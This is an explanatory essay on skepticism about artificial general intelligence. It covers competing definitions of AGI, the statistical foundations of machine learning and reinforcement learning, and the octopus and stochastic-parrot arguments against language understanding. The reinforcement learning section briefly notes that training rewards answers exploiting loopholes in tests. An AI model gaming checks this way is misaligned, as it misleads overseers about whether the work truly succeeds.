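# Skepticism about artificial general intelligence: the claims that it is decades away and that machine learning is only statistics

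## What the skeptics claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. Several large technology companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders say that it will arrive within a few years or that it already has. Many scientists and critics do not believe them. These skeptics argue that today's systems only pick up statistical patterns in data, that AGI is decades away or impossible for machines to achieve, and that the excitement about it comes more from marketing, old promises and science fiction than from evidence. People often make these claims together, but someone can accept one and reject another without contradiction.

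### Learning programs and what they can do now

Machine learning is programming by example. To build a spam filter, a programmer could write rules by hand, such as blocking every message that offers a prize. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted and runs a procedure called training, which adjusts numbers inside the filter a little at a time until its output agrees with the sorting. The program is often a neural network, made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights, which are set by training rather than by hand.

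A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. They then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers or actions and those that score well become more likely.

A chatbot is an LLM that replies to messages. Software can turn an LLM into an AI agent, which takes actions, by giving it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the controls of a computer. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats the process until its output indicates that the task is finished.

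Agents are the main reason a picture of AI formed in 2023 is out of date in December 2026. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September, and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes a demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and reported the results in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a small USB keyboard that had no public instructions and wrote six games for it. It also chose a research question about company registration fees, found the data and wrote a paper that Mollick considered better than the usual work of second-year doctoral students. Another Claude model, working with the mathematician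 Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The models' weaknesses have changed too. The research paper ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. A course website it built was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify this problem until Mollick complained. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

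### What counts as AGI

Whether such systems are close to AGI depends heavily on what the term means, and its meaning has drifted. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work almost anywhere that human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 for a book that the researcher Ben Goertzel was planning. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg recalled intending it as the name of a field of study. Most AI programs of the time did one thing, such as playing poker, and he and Goertzel wanted a label for the older ambition of building a machine that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics. Then people online began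 to ask when AGI would arrive, using the term for a kind of system that had no agreed definition.

The meaning of "AGI" then shifted a second time. Many people now use it for a system that is both general and far better than humans, which the field's pioneers would have called superintelligence. Musser (2026) explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that generality and level of ability are different dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Anyone who uses "AGI" to mean a system with both qualities will naturally predict a later date for it.

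OpenAI's 2018 charter gives one of the three definitions of AGI that recur in the argument over dates: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition sets an economic standard that requires breadth and independence from human direction, but it does not mention creativity or how the system learns. Because it says "most," a system could meet the standard and still be unable to do many jobs.

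Legg defines "minimal AGI" as a system that can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do," and has proposed a two-stage test for it. Testers would first give the system a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, on which they know how people typically perform. A single failure would disqualify it. If it passed them all, a team of people would get a month or two, with permission to look inside the system, to find any ordinary mental task that it still fails. Legg would say that minimal AGI had been reached only if the team found none. Legg uses "full AGI" for a later stage that covers the whole span of human thought, including inventing new physical theories and composing great symphonies.

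Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, reserves the term "AGI," without a qualifier, for something close to that later stage. In a January 2026 interview that Marcus (2026) quotes in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said the system must have all human cognitive capabilities, adding "and I mean all." It would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just prove an existing one. It would have to do what Einstein did with general relativity, or create a new genre of art as Picasso did. Hassabis also wanted the kind of physical intelligence athletes have, which Legg's definition leaves out.

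These definitions differ enough that the same forecast can be right under one and wrong under another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known skeptics, shares Hassabis's definition and wrote in 2026 that AGI will not come this decade. If a system passed Legg's two-stage test in 2029 but no AI had produced a theory comparable to general relativity, Marcus would be right by Hassabis's definition and wrong by Legg's. Optimists face the same problem. Legg expects full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, so a forecast of "AGI by 2028" could be right about minimal AGI and wrong about full AGI. Legg has said that people who give very different dates are often using different definitions, and that some of them expect the same things to happen as Legg does.

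Other researchers have tried to define AGI in a way that can be measured. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) took a well-educated adult as the standard, split intelligence into ten domains using a theory from human psychology, and adapted human tests for each. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, with a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. This kind of score gives credit for partial success, whereas under Legg's test the same system would simply fail. The researcher François Chollet rejects performance as the measure and looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a similar complaint about today's models. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read less, and would still learn and reason better.

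In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several families of AGI definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on staged levels of ability, psychological testing and skill acquisition did not, and economic definitions left it undecided without evidence that machines were replacing labor. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring. The sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts may not apply to the models of late 2026. The disagreement among the definitions is the more durable result, since better models will not by themselves settle which definition to use.

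At the launch of Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026) and said that it no longer triggered any clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Within two weeks of the launch, Legg was saying that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, had argued in 2023 that the most important parts of AGI already existed.

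### Four claims that people run together

Behind the slogan that AI is only statistics and AGI is decades away stand four claims:

- A description: machine learning is a form of statistics.
- A limit: statistical learning cannot produce general intelligence.
- A date: AGI is decades away.
- A diagnosis: people expect AGI soon because of hype and fiction, and the evidence does not support them.

The slogan "machine learning is only statistics" combines two claims, that machine learning is a statistical method and that this method cannot amount to much. The second claim, implied by the word "only", needs its own argument.

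Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, accepts that LLMs learn by predicting the next word but denies that this limits what they can do. Predicting words well, Agüera y Arcas told Musser, takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. A person who loses speech to brain damage can still play chess, but language and reasoning are not so cleanly separate in an LLM, so training on language prepares it for an open-ended range of other tasks. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, attributes claims that AGI is here to a confusion of "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations with intelligence itself." Both sides agree that the models approximate patterns in data, but they disagree about what a good enough approximation can do. The title of a 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently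 proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocks the inference that a statistical model must be limited. "Stochastic parrot" is a critics' label from 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability.

Legg accepts a limit on current methods but rejects the claim that AGI is decades away. In the 2025 interview, Legg said that bigger models and more data would not be enough, and that a system able to keep learning on the job might need new parts, such as a memory for recent events that gradually feeds back into the underlying model. Legg still guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away. Most skeptics assert a stronger limit than this, but the same reasoning applies. Even if statistical learning alone cannot produce AGI, a forecast has to allow for every method researchers might try, including combinations of statistical learning with something else. Someone who is sure that today's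 approach will fail still has to estimate how long the missing pieces will take.

Believing that AGI is decades away also does not imply that people who expect it sooner have fallen for a sales pitch or a film. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that put the median forecast for machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers at 2047, with a 10 percent chance by 2027. A researcher who gives those answers thinks AGI is probably two decades off, but can still regard people who expect it sooner as making a reasonable bet on uncertain evidence.

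Some people accept much of the skeptics' criticism of the term AGI but reject the claim that it is decades away. Hassabis objected in January 2026 to companies turning AGI into "a marketing term," and by October expected the real thing within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal (2026). The criticism of the term is central to *The Myth of AGI*, in which Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025) call AGI a vague term whose definitions mostly suit the finances of the companies using it or the beliefs of a fringe movement. Their example of a precise definition is a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. They offer no date of their own, and their argument does not need one, since asking when AGI will arrive makes little sense if the term refers to nothing specific.

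### The main skeptical camps

Skeptics fall into several groups. Critics of language models, including Bender, hold that a program trained to predict words from other words does not understand what the words mean. Others, including Marcus and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think that machines could become generally intelligent but that today's models lack essential parts. Two days after the Riemann proof was announced, LeCun pointed out that there was still no car able to drive itself everywhere and no robot close to matching an eight-year-old, as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Some philosophers and scientists argue that no computer of any design could have general intelligence. Others grant that AI may become very capable but expect it to take decades to change the world, because companies, laws and habits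 change slowly. Some skeptics rely mainly on history, noting that AI researchers have predicted thinking machines since the 1950s and that the predicted dates have repeatedly passed without them.

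## In what sense machine learning is statistics

The claim that machine learning is statistics is close to correct as a description. Developers train most modern models, including large language models, by maximum likelihood estimation, which statisticians have used since the 1920s.

### Fitting a function to data

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) adapts a textbook example in which a shopper wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by their color and softness. The shopper has tasted *n* mangoes and recorded the color and softness of each and whether it was good. A model here is any rule that predicts from a mango's color and softness whether it is good. Learning means choosing one rule from a set of candidates.

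The shopper would like the rule with the lowest true risk, which is the probability of misjudging a mango picked at random from the market. Nobody can calculate that without knowing the whole market. The shopper can calculate the empirical risk, which is the average error on the mangoes already tasted:

$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $h$ is the rule, $x_i$ is the color and softness of mango number *i*, and $y_i$ is the verdict on it. The loss function $\ell$ turns each prediction into a penalty. For a yes-or-no verdict, the penalty can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a quantity such as a price, it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the candidate rule with the smallest average penalty.

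This procedure minimizes error on old data, but its users want low error on new data. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) traces the main difficulty of machine learning to that mismatch. A rule generalizes if it also works on cases outside its training data. To prove anything about generalization, theorists usually assume that old and new cases are independent draws from the same source. Their guarantees no longer apply if the source changes, as when a shopper moves to a country with a different variety of mango.

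### The loss behind a language model

Maximum likelihood, the method from the 1920s, starts from a different idea. The model gives a probability to every possible outcome, and the statistician picks the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed data as probable as possible. If the observations are independent, the probability of the whole data set is a product with one factor per observation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Flipping the sign turns a search for the largest value into a search for the smallest, and dividing by *n* does not affect which parameters win. The result is

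$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimization again, with $-\log p$ as the loss. The loss is small when the model gave the actual outcome a high probability and large when it gave that outcome a probability near zero. Wilson (2025) shows in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the same formula produces other familiar losses. It gives the squared difference when errors follow a bell curve, and cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, when the outcome is one of several categories.

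To apply this to text, break the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments. The probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. That is a rule of probability and involves no approximation. The average loss over a text of *T* tokens is therefore

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

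Next-token prediction means making this number small. It is maximum likelihood applied to text.

Suppose a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, is trained on three sentences: "the cat sat," "the cat ran," and "the dog sat." The word after "the" is "cat" twice and "dog" once. If the model gives "cat" the probability $p$ and "dog" the rest, the likelihood of these observations is $p^2(1-p)$. This is highest at $p=2/3$, where its derivative, $2p-3p^2$, is zero. The probabilities that best fit the corpus are the shares of times each word followed "the", so learning here amounts to counting.

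The average loss after "the" is then

$$-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\approx 0.64$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A model that split its bet evenly would average 0.69, and one that gave "cat" 90 percent would average 0.84. A model that was certain of "cat" would have an infinite loss, because "dog" did occur. No model can get below 0.64 at this point in this corpus, however clever it is, because the three sentences begin identically and then differ.

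### From a table of counts to a network

The table of counts gives "the dog ran" a probability of zero because "ran" never follows "dog" in the corpus. An old fix is to add one to every count. With a vocabulary of five words, "ran" then has a probability of 1/6 after "dog." But "the" also has a probability of 1/6, so "the dog the" comes out exactly as likely as "the dog ran." Longer contexts make the problem much worse. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-word contexts, and nobody has ever written most of them, so a table of counts can't usefully predict what follows them.

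A neural network replaces the table with a function that returns probabilities for any context. It represents each token as a list of numbers, combines the lists through its layers, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is the same as before, but every context now shares the same weights, so an adjustment that improves the prediction in one context also changes the predictions in others. In a large body of text, "cat" and "dog" appear in many of the same places, and training tends to give them similar lists of numbers. Much of what the network learns about the words that follow "cat" then carries over to "dog," so it can give "the dog ran" a high probability even if the sentence never appeared in the training text.

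Wilson thinks this kind of learned similarity is largely what distinguishes neural networks from other methods. Many older methods also compute a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi(x)$, but their users fix the features $\phi$ in advance, whereas a network learns them along with the weights. Wilson's example is a program that estimates the angle of a face in a photograph. Two faces turned to the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, so comparing raw pixels helps little. A network can learn an internal representation in which those two photographs are close together, and can then estimate an angle of 60 degrees after training only on quite different angles.

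The loss function does not require any of this. On the three-sentence corpus, the table of counts, including its zeros, has the lowest possible training loss. A flexible network trained for long enough on those sentences would also push the probability of "ran" after "dog" toward zero. In a realistic corpus, most long contexts occur only once or never, and the training loss does not directly constrain the predictions for those that never occur. Those predictions depend on the network's design, how training searches for weights, and the patterns in the data.

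### What Sargent and Jordan meant

Thomas Sargent, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2011, gave the slogan some of its respectability. "The foundation of AI is statistics," Sargent told students in Peking University HSBC Business School's *Dialogue with a Nobel Laureate*, by which he meant choosing a class of functions and a method for fitting them to data. Sargent (2023), in *Sources of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a small example in which someone records the length of the day at one place for a year, which makes a table of 730 numbers. The person then guesses a formula with two adjustable parameters and uses calculus to find the values that fit best. Those two parameters summarize the table and predict the length of days outside it.

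Sargent did not mean this as a put-down. The essay's hero is Galileo, who rolled balls down inclined planes, tabulated distances and times, and found that the distance grew with the square of the time whatever the ball weighed. Sargent calls this maybe the first example of machine learning, and it helped lead to Newton's physics. The essay also describes human intelligence largely as recognizing patterns and making choices, and in the dialogue Sargent said that answering the students' questions was much the same as what an AI does inside a machine. Sargent also did not say "only," and the essay lists physics, biology and economics beside statistics as sources of AI's tools.

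Michael I. Jordan, who holds posts in computer science and statistics at Berkeley, made a different argument, mainly about where attention should go. His 2019 essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, quoted in Equitable Growth's *We call them "AI", but that confuses and distracts us*, complains that the idea of "an intelligence in silicon that rivals our own" entertains and distracts people. As *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) summarizes it, Jordan distinguished AI's original aim of imitating human thought from systems such as search engines, which extend what people can perceive and decide. He separated both from what he called intelligent infrastructure, the networks that make huge numbers of decisions alongside people and on which modern transport, medicine and finance depend. Jordan also judged that no rival intelligence was emerging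 in 2019, which later evidence could overturn, but he did not offer a proof that statistical methods are limited in what they can achieve.

Other writers have said more strongly that machine learning is statistics. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025) calls artificial intelligence "applied statistics at scale," though it also credits computer science with the "how" of learning. Marcus, one of the skeptics, described deep learning (neural networks with many layers) as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns" in *Deep Learning* (2018).

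### Two cultures of statistics

Statisticians have disagreed about whether neural networks belong to their subject. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided the profession into two cultures. Data modelers begin by assuming how nature produced the data, for example that a professor's salary is a weighted sum of performance measures plus random noise. They then estimate the weights and interpret them as information about the world. Algorithmic modelers treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well, which they judge by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. Breiman estimated that 98 percent of statisticians were data modelers. The other 2 percent, and many people outside the field, used neural networks among other tools.

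Breiman came to this view as a consultant. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a program could detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into. Standard statistical methods were hard to adapt because the spectra varied so much in length. Breiman's team wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about a spectrum and used 25,000 known compounds to build a decision tree from them. The tree was 95 percent accurate, both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. Breiman described the method to a friend, a prominent statistician, whose first question was "What's the model for the data?"

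People who call machine learning "just statistics" often have the data modeling culture in mind, with its simple models such as a straight line whose slope anyone can interpret. Neural networks come from the other culture, where researchers deliberately gave up that simplicity. On a test of recognizing printed letters, Breiman cut the error rate from 12.4 percent to 3.4 percent by replacing one readable decision tree with a forest of trees that nobody could follow. *Statistics at a Crossroads* treats the old boundary between statistics and machine learning as unimportant and holds that the two have essentially the same goals. If so, the word "statistics" covers methods of almost any complexity and does not imply that the fitted function is simple.

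### Networks that memorize and still generalize

In the 2010s neural networks began to break one of the best-known rules of thumb in statistics, that a model that fits its training data perfectly has probably overfitted. This means it has followed the accidents of its sample and will do badly on new cases. The classical theory explains overfitting through capacity, a measure of how flexibly a set of candidate rules can fit arbitrary data. Straight lines have low capacity, while the set of all polynomial curves has infinite capacity. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved the theory's central theorem, that with enough data from any source, the training error of every candidate rule is a reliable guide to its error on new cases from that source if and only if the capacity is finite. This guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower.

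Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether low capacity could explain the success of neural networks. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. It fitted every training image and classified between 86 and 89 percent of new images correctly, depending on the settings. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones, so that a picture of a cat might be labeled a truck. Trained the same way, the same network again fitted every training image, but it classified only 9.78 percent of new images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

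A network that can memorize 50,000 arbitrary labels has far too much capacity for the classical guarantee to be useful, yet it generalized when trained on the true labels. Deliberate measures against complexity could not explain this, because switching off the ones the researchers tried reduced accuracy by only about three percentage points. The result does not contradict the theorem because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theorem specifies when success is guaranteed, and a model can succeed without a guarantee. The expectation that such networks would fail was an intuition that had developed around the theory.

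Belkin and colleagues studied how error depends on model size by fitting models with more and more features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. At first the error on new images fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training image exactly, and at that size the model was useless for classification. Past the peak the error fell again and eventually dropped below its earlier minimum, a pattern called double descent. Their explanation is that a model with barely enough features can fit the data only with a very irregular function. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and the fitting procedure picked the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be the smoothest. The researchers found the same pattern in forests of decision trees, so it is not limited to neural networks. Wilson traces it back at least to a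 1989 paper.

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. A polynomial of very high degree can be fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. If the data lie on a line, the fit will be a line, because higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial will bend as much as it must to pass through every point. This simple model can memorize noise and still generalize from real patterns, just as the network did, because it combines great flexibility with a penalty that favors simple solutions.

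An old theorem expresses the same idea. Before looking at the data, give each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to no more than one. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $R(h)$ is the true risk. The size of the whole set of rules does not appear in the formula. What counts is the weight of the rule that training actually finds. If the weights favor rules that fit into a short computer file, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is roughly the length of the file in bits times 0.69. Suppose a network fits 50,000 training images and compresses to 1,000 bytes. At 95 percent confidence, its error on new images is at most about 24 percentage points above its training error. Now suppose that it has memorized 50,000 random labels. Recording those labels takes about 166,000 bits whatever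 the method of compression, so the network cannot fit into a smaller file. The square root then exceeds 1, and the formula guarantees nothing. The same theorem therefore separates the two cases in the random-label experiment. Wilson cites an actual bound of this kind for a network with millions of weights, which limits its error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6 percent.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. The bound is useful only if the rules that fit the data are also compressible, and the theorem does not explain why they would be. A rule that is short in one coding scheme can be long in another, so whether it counts as "simple" depends on the scheme. Wilson answers that real-world data and neural networks both tend toward patterns with short descriptions, and there is experimental support for this. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard it as a substantial assumption about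 the world that itself needs explaining, and they seem to be right that the theorem alone cannot establish it. But they accept that networks generalize and dispute only the explanation, so their objection gives skeptics no argument for a limit on what networks can learn.

It also applies less directly to language models. The puzzle concerns overparameterized models, which have more weights than training examples, and Wilson notes that many LLMs are not overparameterized because their training texts are so large.

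### Rewards in place of human text

The methods described so far fit a model to existing data. In an LLM's first stage of training, those data are mostly human writing, so the model with the lowest loss is one that reproduces human writers' habits, including their mistakes. Suppose that in some corpus, 90 percent of the people who write "7 × 8 =" continue with 56 and the other 10 percent with 54. Maximum likelihood trains the model to predict the two answers in the same proportions. A model that always answered 56 would be correct every time, but its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to the 54s in the corpus.

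Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has a different objective. A checkable task is one whose result a program can test automatically. Examples are a piece of code that comes with tests and a formal proof, written so that software can verify every step. The model receives a problem $x$ and produces an answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The checker returns a reward $r(x,y)$, say 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Training then looks for weights that make the expected reward as large as possible:

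$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

In the multiplication example, the expected reward is the probability that the model answers 56. It is highest when the model always answers 56, regardless of what the people in the corpus wrote.

The usual way to climb toward that maximum uses the identity

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

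In practice the developers have the model attempt each problem many times, score the attempts, and average the results. The term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is the same one that maximum likelihood uses to make a text more probable. With rewards of 0 and 1, the basic method amounts to maximum likelihood on the model's own successful answers, with a fresh batch of attempts after each update. The technique is statistical, since it estimates an average from a random sample, but the examples now come from the model, and the checker determines which ones count.

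This weakens a popular argument that a system trained to predict human text can at best recombine what people have written. A proof that no person has written can still receive full reward, and training will then make the steps that led to it more likely. Sargent's longer list of sources fits this stage of training better than the slogan that machine learning is only statistics, because Sargent also credits economists with decades of work on computing good strategies in games, through methods such as searching a tree of possible moves, and reinforcement learning is also about choosing actions.

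The method has limits. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a few thousand attempts will probably produce a correct solution to reinforce, but if it never succeeds, every reward is zero and the basic method leaves the model unchanged. If the tests have a loophole, training rewards answers that exploit it. Many important tasks, such as judging whether a business plan is sound, have no automatic checker. Human text also keeps much of its influence, because the model starts from what it learned from that text, and developers often penalize it for drifting too far from that starting point.

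### Why a limit needs another premise

A training objective scores a function's outputs but doesn't specify how the function computes them. Suppose two networks are trained on text that contains thousands of addition problems. One has stored the answers, while the other adds the digits column by column and carries. They can have the same loss on the training problems, and "statistical pattern learner" describes the training of both. Their answers differ only on sums that were not in the text.

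Breiman trained a neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data, each giving a different picture of how the inputs related to the output. The data, the objective and the design of the network together did not determine which function the network learned. Even Marcus, in the 2018 paper where he called deep learning a statistical technique, noted that networks form internal units that respond to things like horizontal lines. These units are not specified in the loss function, but form because detecting such features helps lower the loss.

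Concluding that a system cannot be generally intelligent because it learned by statistical fitting requires another premise, that no computation such fitting can find would be enough. Skeptics have offered several versions of this premise. Those who call LLMs stochastic parrots hold that text alone cannot supply meaning, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that fitting curves to observations does not yield an understanding of causes. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, describes neural networks as "static function approximators" and concludes that they cannot become AGI at any scale. That conclusion also depends on Bui's claim that intelligence requires a system able to reorganize its own structure, which current networks supposedly cannot do. Bui argues for this on conceptual grounds, without an experiment that would test it.

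Optimists also cannot infer from a low loss that a network has learned to add, let alone to reason, because the network may have stored the answers. To find out, researchers have to give it problems whose answers it could not have stored, or look inside it and work out what it computes.

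## The view that predicting text gives no understanding

One argument that statistics limits machine learning is that text leaves out what words mean. In the best-known version, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however large the system is and however much text it gets. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has since denied that "AI" names any coherent set of technologies, but the 2020 argument does not depend on that.

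### Form and meaning

By form, Bender and Koller mean whatever anyone can observe of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. If $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of things people intend to communicate, then meaning is a set of pairs,

$$M\subseteq E\times I$$

where the pair $(e,i)$ belongs to $M$ if people can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$. This takes more than a dictionary. A listener who hears that a photographer asked someone to "do a Napoleon" has to work out that the photographer wanted a pose with one hand inside the coat.

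The argument from these definitions is that the training text and the task of predicting the next token involve only members of $E$. Nothing in the data picks out a member of $I$, so the data cannot determine which pairs belong to $M$. More text would not change this, because it would add only more members of $E$.

The philosopher John Searle made a related argument in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books, and concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding them. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Bender and Koller extend Searle's argument from the running program to its training, during which the system also has access only to form.

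Bender and Koller offer two simplified tests. In the first, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample outputs, and then asked to run a program. In the second, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on unlabeled photographs, and then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are unfair, and say this is their point, because the unfairness comes from what the training data lack. They add that children do not learn language from form alone either. For example, Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not pick up German from it.

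### The octopus test

In Bender and Koller's main thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely good at finding statistical patterns but knows no English and cannot visit or observe the islands. In time, O learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

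Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks how it worked. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it cannot build one. But it may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, which B often answered with "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. That may well satisfy A. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. O cannot give a useful answer, because that requires knowing what sticks can do to a bear. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

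The story contains two claims, that O does not understand and that O's ignorance will eventually show. Bender and Koller defend the second, a prediction about behavior, by arguing that people always have new things to communicate, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a network that lacks understanding in their sense could instead learn a function that gives good answers to messages it has never received, as the network that adds column by column does for new sums. The descendants of GPT-2 have provided evidence against the prediction. In Mollick's test, Claude Fable 5.2 worked out how to control a keyboard that had no public instructions, which is harder than commenting on a catapult. This doesn't fully refute the prediction, because Fable's training went beyond predicting text.

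The first claim, that O lacks understanding, is much harder to test. In 2020 some programs could already translate after training only on separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs matched ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they then suggested that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender can say the same about any other task a system succeeds at, so performance alone cannot refute the claim. If a system could translate, write software and prove theorems without understanding anything in this sense, its lack of understanding would tell us little about when machines will be able to do most of what people do.

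### What "stochastic parrot" meant

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote mostly about the problems with building ever larger language models, including the energy used in training, the prejudices in text collected from the web, and data sets too big for anyone to document. The famous phrase, in which "stochastic" means governed by chance, comes from a passage about why people take a model's output to be meaningful. They wrote that a language model haphazardly stitches together pieces of language from its training data, guided by how likely those pieces are to go together and "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot."

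They trace the readers' mistake to ordinary conversation, in which speakers rely on knowledge they share with their listeners, and listeners work out what a speaker believes and wants. People also do this when reading a stranger's writing, interpreting the words using a rough picture of the author. They cannot easily stop when the text comes from a machine. The reader finds an intention that fits and experiences the text as coherent, although on this account only the reader has contributed any meaning. A does this when taking the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!" as praise.

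The habit can do harm because no one is accountable for the words. Bender and colleagues cite a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Translation software mistranslated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. They expect more such errors to go unnoticed as machine text becomes more fluent, because clumsy wording will no longer alert readers.

Good evidence supported the parrot description at the time. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Then researchers added versions of the test items with one part negated, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. But researchers have to repeat such tests on later models before drawing the same conclusion about them.

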